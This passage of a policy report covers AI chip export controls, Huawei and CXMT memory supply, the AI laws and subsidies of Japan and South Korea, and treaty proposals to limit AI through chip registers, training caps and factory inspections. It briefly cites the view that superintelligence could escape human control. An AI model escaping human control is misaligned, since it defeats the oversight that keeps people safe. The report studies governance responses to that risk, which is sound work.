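Foreign HBM would therefore supply over 40% of the computing power that Huawei adds in 2026, almost two years after the restrictions began. The smuggling figures are the least certain, because Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls them speculative.

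China's own HBM is arriving slowly. CXMT has reportedly postponed its HBM3, a generation that Korean firms have sold for years, to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch uses, show CXMT increasing the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

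### The compute available to Chinese laboratories

Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents are less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues for keeping the controls and reaches a similar figure. TrendForce reports that he expected Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on optimistic assumptions about Huawei's output.

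Laboratories also use chips from earlier years and from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the likely supply and got about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino started from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and got nearly the same number.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Corvino found a minimum of 558,000 H100 equivalents, including about 128,000 for training. Corvino's estimate of 2.8 million assumes that China uses only 20% of its total capacity at any time; at 40%, the estimate would be 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

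Chinese companies also rent computing power, which isn't counted in Huawei's output or the number of chips in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute. The US rule of November 2026 limits such rentals, but it is too recent to have had much effect.

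### The gap between models

The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these figures suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. An earlier tracker based on the same firm's index, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put China's GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

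Harder tests may show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. These comparisons all leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) takes the success of Chinese models as a sign that the controls have had limited effect. This point is harder to dismiss than the paper's claim that AI progress had reached a plateau, which events since February have disproved. If the controls were meant to keep China years behind, they have failed so far.

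But a small gap does not show that the controls had no effect, because some of the best-known Chinese models did not depend on restricted chips. CSIS reports that DeepSeek trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100s that it had reportedly bought before October 2022, and R1 on H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. These models show that the early controls were incomplete and late, but not what happens when a laboratory cannot get good chips.

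Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Besides the HBM, Huawei got about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, according to Epoch. Smuggling and rented American chips have given Chinese laboratories far more compute than the controls were supposed to allow, so their success is partly evidence of poor enforcement.

Better algorithms help a follower catch up too. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a laboratory with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in about three years. The actual gap is a few months, so either the best Chinese laboratories have much more than a twenty-fifth of their American rivals' compute, or they are getting help from elsewhere.

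Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, probably helps Chinese developers keep up. It lets them avoid much of the computation that went into discovering how to produce those answers. Distillation can keep a follower close behind but is less useful for overtaking the leader, so the controls might be preventing a Chinese lead even if they barely affect how far behind Chinese developers are.

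Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips is the most direct evidence that the controls delayed a leading laboratory. The controls appear to have slowed Chinese AI somewhat, and have probably done more to limit how many people can use it than how good the best model is. The data do not support an estimate of the delay in months.

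### Where the memory and machines went

There is little sign that the controls slowed AI worldwide. Sales of chip-making equipment reached a record $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). SEMI, which compiled the figures, linked the growth to investment in AI. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025, and the newer chips are much faster.

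Other buyers take most of the machines and memory that China cannot buy. A worldwide shortage of chip-making equipment has itself pushed Chinese factories towards domestic suppliers, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). HBM is so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the memory in its flagship chip for 2027, according to Epoch.

Diverting memory from China may even have increased the world's computing power, because a gigabyte of HBM supports more computation in Nvidia's chips than in Huawei's. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic with each gigabyte, although the two companies get about the same memory bandwidth from it. The effect is small either way, since the Huawei chips that use foreign HBM amount to less than 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

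The controls may also have slowed AI outside China indirectly. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models and methods, so a shortage of compute in China may have deprived other developers of some useful ideas. In the longer run, though, the controls may increase the world's supply of AI chips by pushing China to build its own chip industry, much as Japan's 2019 restrictions encouraged production in South Korea. TrendForce reports that China hopes to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within a year or two.

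### The Japanese and Korean share

The American, Dutch and Japanese equipment controls took effect within about a year of each other and covered many of the same machines, so trade data cannot separate their effects. The bottlenecks in Chinese production are better evidence of which country's goods matter most.

SMIC's transistor density is low mainly because it lacks Dutch EUV machines. Without them, it has little use for EUV resist and coaters, so Japan's controls on those products have almost no effect. Japan's controls on other machines may have made advanced production slower or more expensive, but there is no public evidence of how much.

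In some ways Japan has made the American controls less effective. Tokyo Electron still services machines in advanced Chinese factories, and Japanese suppliers can supply substitutes for some of the parts that Chinese toolmakers can no longer get from the United States. Epoch also lists several Japanese machines for thinning, cutting and stacking memory chips that China can buy with few or no restrictions. The list includes Tokyo Electron's machines for etching holes through silicon, but this entry may be out of date because METI added some such machines to its export control list in 2025.

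South Korea matters more than Japan because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the United States imposed the restriction on HBM exports. Samsung supplied most of the stockpile that let Huawei keep making AI chips, and South Korea's own export rules have probably contributed very little to the HBM shortage.

Korean memory is also likely to become less important. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would hold it back almost as much as its shortage of memory.

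## Japan's and South Korea's AI laws and chip subsidies

A rule to slow AI in general would have to limit domestic training runs or chip output as well as exports. Japan and South Korea both have general AI laws, but neither sets such a limit, and both governments are spending heavily to get more chips and data centres.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. In its outline of the law, the Cabinet Office gave two reasons for it: Japan was lagging behind in AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology.

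Most of the Act deals with the first problem. Its aims include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan and making the country's AI industry more competitive (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, English text from Japanese Law Translation, 2025). Article 12 requires the government to expand large computing facilities and open them to researchers and companies.

Under Article 16, officials respond to harm mainly by collecting information, analysing cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and then offering guidance and advice. The article also mentions "other necessary measures", but this could hardly support a binding limit on training, because the Act contains no power to issue orders and no penalties. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government policy, but they face no penalty if they don't.

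### The amendment drafted in November 2026

Because of this weakness, some companies refused to cooperate when officials carried out inquiries under Article 16. A government working group began reviewing the law on 28 October 2026, and on 11 November officials showed it a first draft of new rules, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The draft would create legal duties only for AI above a certain level of performance, and only for certain risks.

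The group's fuller outline followed a week later. 日本時事新聞 reported that the outline listed the risks as misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. Providers of powerful AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer official requests for information. Officials could recommend further measures and then order them.

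The outline rejects regulating AI development or use as such and would leave Japan's policy of promoting AI unchanged. The penalties are deliberately indirect. A company would not break the law by training a huge model, and officials could punish it for neglecting safeguards only if it then ignored an order or a demand for a report.

The group has not chosen a performance threshold. Officials compared the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with California's 10^26, and one member argued for also measuring what a model can do, since the compute needed for a given ability will fall. Either kind of threshold would determine who has duties but would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

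The power to issue orders could matter more, because if the final bill lets officials demand better safeguards before a company offers a model, they could delay its release in Japan. But the outline applies to AI services with a certain amount of use in Japan, so the developer could probably keep training the model and sell it elsewhere. At the first meeting, members pointed out that no law covers development and testing, and suggested studying emergency orders. An emergency power over development would come much closer to a rule for slowing AI, but the outline does not include one.

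On 27 November a government AI panel outlined a bill to revise Japan's AI law, which would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that the proposed penalties are up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. These figures come from a minor technology site and could change before the Diet votes.

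AI companies disagree about how strict the rules should be. Google asked the working group to avoid duties that apply before a model's release. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including a risk report every six months. Neither proposal would limit the amount of computation.

### Japan's spending on chips and computing power

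The Act also requires a national plan for promoting AI. Japan's cabinet adopted the first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), in December 2025. It adopted the second on 14 July 2026 and intends to update the plan every year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). Both plans aim to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". A draft of the first set a target for half the population to use AI, and eventually 80%, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025).

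*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) calls for more data centres, a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, research on advanced AI chips, and greater chip production capacity. It also cites official projections of public and private investment by the 2040 fiscal year, which total about 102 trillion yen for chips, AI robots and AI built for particular industries. Projections that far ahead are mostly aspirations, but they show that officials are planning for growth until 2040.

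One aim of the plan is "strategic indispensability", which means making other countries depend on Japan. According to the plan, Japan will become more indispensable than ever in chips, equipment and materials, which will increase its negotiating power. If this succeeds, a Japanese restriction on AI would be more effective. But the government wants that power to secure Japan's own supplies and sell more, and using it to slow AI would damage the industries the government is paying to build.

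Japan's largest chip subsidy goes to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. In November 2025 METI set out plans that would bring total public support for the company to about 2.9 trillion yen by March 2028. Japan has also promised up to 1.2 trillion yen for TSMC's factories in Kumamoto. Under that scheme, a subsidised factory must keep producing for at least ten years and respond to requests for more output when chips are scarce, which is the opposite of a production cap. Rapidus depends so heavily on public money that the government could probably persuade it to expand more slowly, but this would have little effect on AI until Rapidus produces chips in large numbers.

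METI also helps Japanese developers directly. Since February 2024, its GENIAC programme has helped them obtain computing power for training large models (Tsuruoka, 2025, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*). Tsuruoka, a METI official, presents AI as a chance to reduce Japan's "digital deficit". In 2024, Japan paid 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad. Someone who sees AI as such a chance will regard a slowdown at home as a lost opportunity, unless other countries slow down too.

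### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law focuses more on very large models. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purposes include protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

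The Act has one set of duties for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use in fields such as health care, transport and loan decisions, and another for "high-performance" AI. The high-performance threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That is 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. To qualify as high-performance, a model above the threshold must also meet criteria that the science minister publishes, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

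A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. If it does these things, it may train a model of any size.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model had yet reached 10^26 FLOP, though it expected some to soon, Asia Business Daily reported. That was doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than that. Officials may have counted only models whose developers had disclosed their training compute, which few leading companies do. Without a way to check training compute, the ministry could miss models that the threshold is meant to cover.

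Enforcement is mild. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that breached the safety duties would face it only after disobeying an order to stop or correct the violation. A developer that can afford 10^26 FLOP would barely notice the fine, though it might care about its reputation or its access to the Korean market. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the ministry was considering a grace period to reduce confusion and the burden on companies. According to ChangHee Kim's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, enforcement is to begin in phases from 2027.

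### Processors and data centres for South Korea

The South Korean government is meanwhile helping developers get closer to its own threshold. In October 2025 Nvidia pledged to give priority to supplying 260,000 of its latest processors to the government and large companies. About 50,000 of these were for the government, and most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Suppose all 260,000 were only as fast as an H100 and ran together at half their peak speed. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in

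10^26 ÷ (260,000 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 770,000 seconds

or about nine days. In practice they will have several owners and many uses. The government began distributing part of a national pool of 10,000 processors in March 2026, and on the same assumptions that pool would need almost eight months.

The pledge is now less certain. Nam (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* that Nvidia's chief executive might leave, which could unsettle partnerships that Korean leaders negotiated with him personally. The electricity shortage that Lee describes may also hold back new data centres. Both obstacles could slow AI in South Korea more than any provision of the AI Basic Act, though the government intends neither.

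South Korea also subsidises chip production, mostly through the tax system. In February 2025 the National Assembly raised the tax credit for large companies' investment in chip factories from 15% to 20%. The government has since set up a 150-trillion-won fund for AI, chips and other strategic industries. The state therefore bears part of the cost when Samsung or SK Hynix builds another HBM line.

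### What it would take to add a limit

Either country would probably need a new statute to limit training or chip output. The table shows what each government could change without one.

| Instrument | Who can change it | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | The Diet | Create binding duties, including a cap on training |
| Japan's AI Basic Plan | The cabinet | Redirect public money, but not bind companies |
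| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The National Assembly | Create binding duties, including a cap on training |
| South Korea's compute threshold | The government, by decree | Extend safety duties to smaller models |
| South Korea's additional criteria for large models | The science minister, by notice | Widen or narrow the group of models above the threshold that have duties |

In 2019, METI took only three days to require individual licences for sales of chip chemicals to Korean buyers, but it has no comparable way to tell a Japanese company to train a smaller model. South Korea could lower its threshold to the European level of 10^25 within months, since the ministry allowed only 40 days for comments on the original decree. More developers would then have to manage and report risks. Some might train slightly smaller models to avoid the paperwork, but that would do little to slow AI.

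Lawmakers could act quickly if they wanted to. The Japanese Act provides for a review when circumstances change, and the government went from a first working-group meeting to the outline of a bill in a month. But a bill to limit training would meet far more resistance than one about reporting and cyberattacks. Some South Korean critics want to weaken the present threshold. The American think tank ITIF called compute thresholds "blunt" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and argued that regulators should look at performance.

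ChangHee Kim, a trade-compliance specialist, has proposed "compute quotas", which would cap the AI computation that an organisation or country may use over a period. Kim observes that export rules cover the number of machines but not how long anyone uses them. A hundred H100s can support a short experiment if they run for two days, but can train and refine a model repeatedly if they run for six months. Neither South Korea nor the United States has adopted such quotas.

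Kim wants to stop sensitive capabilities from building up in the wrong hands, and allies would get higher ceilings, so the quotas would mostly restrict rivals. But a government that ran such a system would have meters and legal powers that it could later use for a general limit, and building these is probably harder than lowering the quotas.

### Agreements with the United States

Japan and South Korea have also promised the United States that they will promote AI. In late October 2025, each country signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and other technologies that does not have the force of a treaty. On AI, the governments agreed to support policies that favour innovation, promote AI exports, from chips to applications, and protect sensitive technology more strictly. They also agreed that their AI safety institutes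 would work together on standards and testing.

Japan and South Korea were among the seven countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains in December 2025, out of nine that met in Washington. Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks* reports that the countries stressed the need to reduce harmful dependencies and cooperate more on minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Many readers thought the declaration's criticism of overcapacity and dumping was aimed at China, though it did not name China. South Korea planned to join working groups on investment, research and staff exchanges.

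Neither agreement requires Japan or South Korea to refuse a particular sale to China, and neither limits AI at home. The United States can cite the promise to protect technology when it asks for tighter controls, and the promise to favour innovation when it argues against a general slowdown. A government could drop either promise without breaking a treaty. Analysts cited by Digital Watch expect disagreements if Washington pushes for tougher measures against China.

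### Public opinion and calls for a slowdown

South Koreans seem unusually relaxed about AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In South Korea, 16% were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 50% in the United States. But the question was about daily life, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot might still support limits on much more powerful systems. The survey also predates the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that led Japan to revise its law.

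Japan's government cited public concern as a reason for the AI Promotion Act, but it has responded to that concern with safety checks. It drafted a plan to double the staff of its AI Safety Institute and loosen personal-data rules to help AI developers, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has a similar position. In December 2025 it urged the government to strengthen the institute so that developers around the world would ask it to evaluate their most advanced models before release. The tests would be voluntary, so a bad result would not automatically stop a release. Five months later the party published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper on turning Japan into an "AI-driven nation". Mandatory tests could slow releases, but the party's general policy is to promote AI.

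No party or legislator in either country appears to have called for a general slowdown of AI. The sharpest domestic criticism of South Korea's law came from civil society groups, which described the planned regulation as "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). One of their main complaints was that the definition of high-risk AI was too narrow. They wanted the safety rules to cover more systems, while industry representatives said the rules would already make Korean AI less competitive.

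## Proposals to limit AI worldwide by limiting chips

Researchers outside Japan and South Korea have drafted detailed plans for a general slowdown, most of which rely on controlling chips. An early example, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), proposed a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) for 20 years. The plan included licences for developers, based on how much computation they use (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025).

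The most complete plan is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could escape human control and kill everyone. They want governments to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

### Training limits and a register of chips

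The draft agreement sorts training runs by the amount of computation:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

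The ban's compute threshold is one hundredth of the threshold at which South Korea's AI Basic Act begins to impose safety duties. ITIF's criticism that compute thresholds are blunt also applies to this ban. Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit what models can do, but that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility and enter its chips in a register. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and would need supervision to scrap broken ones.

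Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If all 10,000 processors in South Korea's national pool were H100s, they could reach 10^24 in little more than a day.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Scher and colleagues think other countries with leverage over AI might join later. Japan and South Korea have such leverage, so they could ask for seats in return for opening their factories.

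### Stricter rules for equipment than for chips

Factories could keep making AI chips, provided inspectors could follow each chip to a registered data centre. The rules on sales would depend on the goods and the buyer:

| Goods | Buyer in a member country | Buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | The United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
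| Other chips at 28 nanometres or better, and equipment for them | No restriction | Permission needed |

Equipment faces stricter rules than chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up its own AI chip industry and then leave.

The rule on equipment also covers sales within a country, so either China or the United States could stop Tokyo Electron from selling a coater to Rapidus in Hokkaido if the machine counted as equipment for AI chips. This may be the hardest provision for Japan to accept.

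South Korea would have more reason to fear the rules on leaving. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and then either hand over its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Read literally, these rules mean South Korea could not leave without giving up its memory industry.

The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods. Officials would decide whether to ban a project or only monitor it. Samsung and SK Hynix compete by releasing new generations of HBM, so a ban on this research could change their business more than the inspections would.

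### From inspecting factories to closing them

Barnett and colleagues list five measures aimed at chip production and rate how ready the technology is. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The last column shows how each measure might apply in Japan or South Korea.

| Measure | Readiness | Possible use in Japan or South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for new chip factories | High | Companies declare building plans, and other governments check by satellite |
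| Restrict equipment and materials | Medium | Ministries license sales of coaters, wafers and photoresist |
| Inspect factories | Medium | Inspectors compare HBM output with an agreed limit |
| Shut factories down verifiably | High | Other governments check electricity use and satellite images |
| Check that new chips have built-in controls | Low | Inspectors test AI processors made by Samsung |

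The ratings do not account for political difficulty. Closing a factory is rated highly because outsiders can easily see that it has stopped operating, even though any government would be reluctant to close one.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Inspectors would only need to check whether the most advanced factories were still running, not what anyone was computing. Barnett and colleagues suggest that, as a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium without the agreement of others.

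Japan comes closer than most countries to being able to limit AI chip production worldwide, because it dominates the supply of EUV photoresist. A ban on exporting it would eventually stop most production at TSMC's and Samsung's most advanced factories. But SMIC, which has no EUV machines, could keep making AI chips unless Japan also withheld older types of photoresist, which would disrupt factories making chips for cars and phones too.

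### Counting stacks at an HBM plant

Scher and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to a later annex, but they suggest starting with HBM, processors, and the steps that turn these into finished servers. Inspectors could compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, as nuclear safeguards inspectors do. The example below uses round, invented numbers for a plant where each HBM stack contains 12 memory chips.

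| Stage | Assumption | Monthly count |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers entering production | | 30,000 |
| Memory chips cut from them | 500 per wafer | 15 million |
| Chips that work | 70% | 10.5 million |
| Stacks assembled | 12 chips each | 875,000 |
| Stacks that work | 80% | 700,000 |

The wafers and finished stacks are easy to count, but inspectors would also need to know how many chips fail. If 70% of the chips worked and the plant reported 69%, it could hide 10,000 stacks a month. That would be enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each, far above the limit for an unregistered cluster.

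Inspectors could test a sample of the chips. They could also compare the number of memory stacks with the number of processors, since a hidden project would need both. To cheat on a large scale, someone would have to hide memory stacks at SK Hynix and matching processors at TSMC or another factory.

Failure rates are also trade secrets. Under the draft, the agreement's technical staff would protect commercial secrets but pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments. SK Hynix would therefore be giving production data to the home governments of its rivals Micron and CXMT. South Korea already punishes leaks of memory technology harshly, so it would probably insist that inspectors report only whether the figures were consistent.

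### Reports from toolmakers

Tokyo Electron would probably have to report the serial number, capabilities, buyer and location of every machine that can make AI chips. It would also have to report later moves and resales, including those of machines it sold before the agreement. The same requirement would have to apply to Lam Research and the smaller Korean toolmakers, or a factory could avoid the reports by changing suppliers.

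Inspectors might learn more from service records than from sales records. Toolmakers have engineers inside many factories, who can see which machines are running and how often parts wear out. If a factory claimed to have halved its output but ordered as many spare parts as before, inspectors would have reason to question the claim. Photoresist sales could provide a second check, because a factory uses more resist with every layer it prints.

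### Laws that could carry these duties

The existing laws in both countries cover exports much better than domestic activity:

| Duty | Closest law in Japan | Closest law in South Korea | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to export HBM, AI chips or equipment | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Foreign Trade Act | Little, since both ministries can add goods to their lists |
| Permission to sell equipment at home | None obvious | None obvious | A new statute |
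| Register of chip clusters | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act | A duty on owners of chips, with serious penalties |
| Ban on large training runs | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act | Any power to forbid training |
| Cap on HBM or processor output | None obvious | None obvious | A new statute |
| Foreign inspectors in chip factories | Chemical weapons law, as a model | Chemical weapons law, as a model | A new statute |

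Japan and South Korea belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and already admit its inspectors to private chemical plants. Scher and colleagues modelled some of their proposed inspections on that treaty, so Japanese and Korean officials would be familiar with the idea. But a chemical plant can carry on as before once inspectors find that it makes no weapons, whereas an HBM plant under a cap would have to produce less.

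Japan would also have to rewrite the chip subsidies that require factories to keep producing.

### Chips already in use

Even if every factory closed, the existing chips would keep running. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on these chips, because the hardware it needs may not exist yet. That was a gamble in 2025 and looks worse now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone. If 1% of them ran together for 100 days at half their peak speed, they could perform

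230,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 10^27 FLOP

This is 1,000 times the limit in the draft agreement.

Scher and colleagues want to register existing chips because, they argue, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if those are a small share of the total. Governments would start on the first day with clusters above 10,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so a cluster of that size needs about 7 megawatts before cooling.

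Small clusters would be much harder to find. The paper estimates that registering those near the 16-chip limit would take until the second year, which makes the 120-day deadline look unrealistic. It also estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records would not show who has those chips, and 100,000 of them working together could reach the banned level in under three hours.

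### Better algorithms

A fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, to offer the same protection after three years, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

Governments would then be regulating single chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

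The proposed response is to restrict the research itself. Governments would ban or monitor work on more efficient training, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. By the paper's estimate, the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of.

This answer is necessary for the plan but is probably its weakest part, because a researcher can test a small idea on legal hardware and share it in a short message. AI systems can also do research themselves. Scher and colleagues recognise that if existing models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train them. In August 2025 they did not think models were clearly good enough for that to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, so an agreement signed today would probably need these more intrusive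 controls.

The powers could also help a government repress its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of one company or a few officials would concentrate power far more.

### China's factories and hidden production

If China stayed out of the agreement, Japan and South Korea could hold back their allies' AI while Chinese companies kept building chips. The draft avoids this by making China a founding member, so inspectors would visit SMIC and CXMT as well as Samsung. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain but still think the industry is concentrated enough to monitor.

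A worldwide limit on AI enforced through chips was more plausible when a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands controlled nearly all of the chip supply chain. Controls aimed at China have encouraged it to develop its own toolmakers and memory producers. If this continues, inspectors will have more factories and suppliers to watch, and the countries that now control the chokepoints will have less leverage. A policy that holds China back for a few years may therefore make a later worldwide limit harder to enforce.

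A completely secret factory for advanced chips seems unlikely, since builders, toolmakers and power companies would know about it. It would be easier to hide AI chips among the output of a legal factory. Production of Huawei's Ascend 950s needs only about 3,600 wafers a month, so a busy phone-chip plant might be able to hide a tenth of that production by adding 360 wafers a month. Inspectors inside the plant could catch this by checking chip designs, and missing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be another clue.

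### Lost sales and ordinary electronics

Scher and colleagues expect little harm to other electronics, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. This is convincing for finished chips but less so for equipment, because the same Japanese etcher or coater can help make both phone and AI processors. If the council refused such a machine, phone makers would lose production too.

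If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were capped, Samsung and SK Hynix could switch some production to ordinary computer memory, since both kinds start as DRAM wafers. During a shortage, this might make phones and laptops cheaper.

The two companies would still lose a lot of money. Under the draft, the council could limit production to enough chips to replace old ones and allow modest growth. On Epoch's estimates, Nvidia will have sold about 10.4 million AI chips over 2025 and 2026. If each lasted five years, replacing them would take about 2.1 million chips a year, or a third of current output. HBM sales might fall by two-thirds. Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 put the two companies' HBM sales at $16.3 billion, so they would lose about $11 billion a quarter, less whatever they earned from ordinary memory.

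The draft includes no compensation for such a loss. It mentions governments buying chips from their owners, or offering cheap electricity to owners who move chips to monitored sites. These measures would mainly benefit data-centre companies, not the Korean and Japanese firms that had expected to supply the next generation of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry. To persuade reluctant countries, they suggest first offering security and access to AI infrastructure, then imposing economic sanctions if that fails. South Korea would probably ask for money as well.

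### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The draft agreement cannot begin without the United States and China. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the agreement as a dialogue on AI.

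Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

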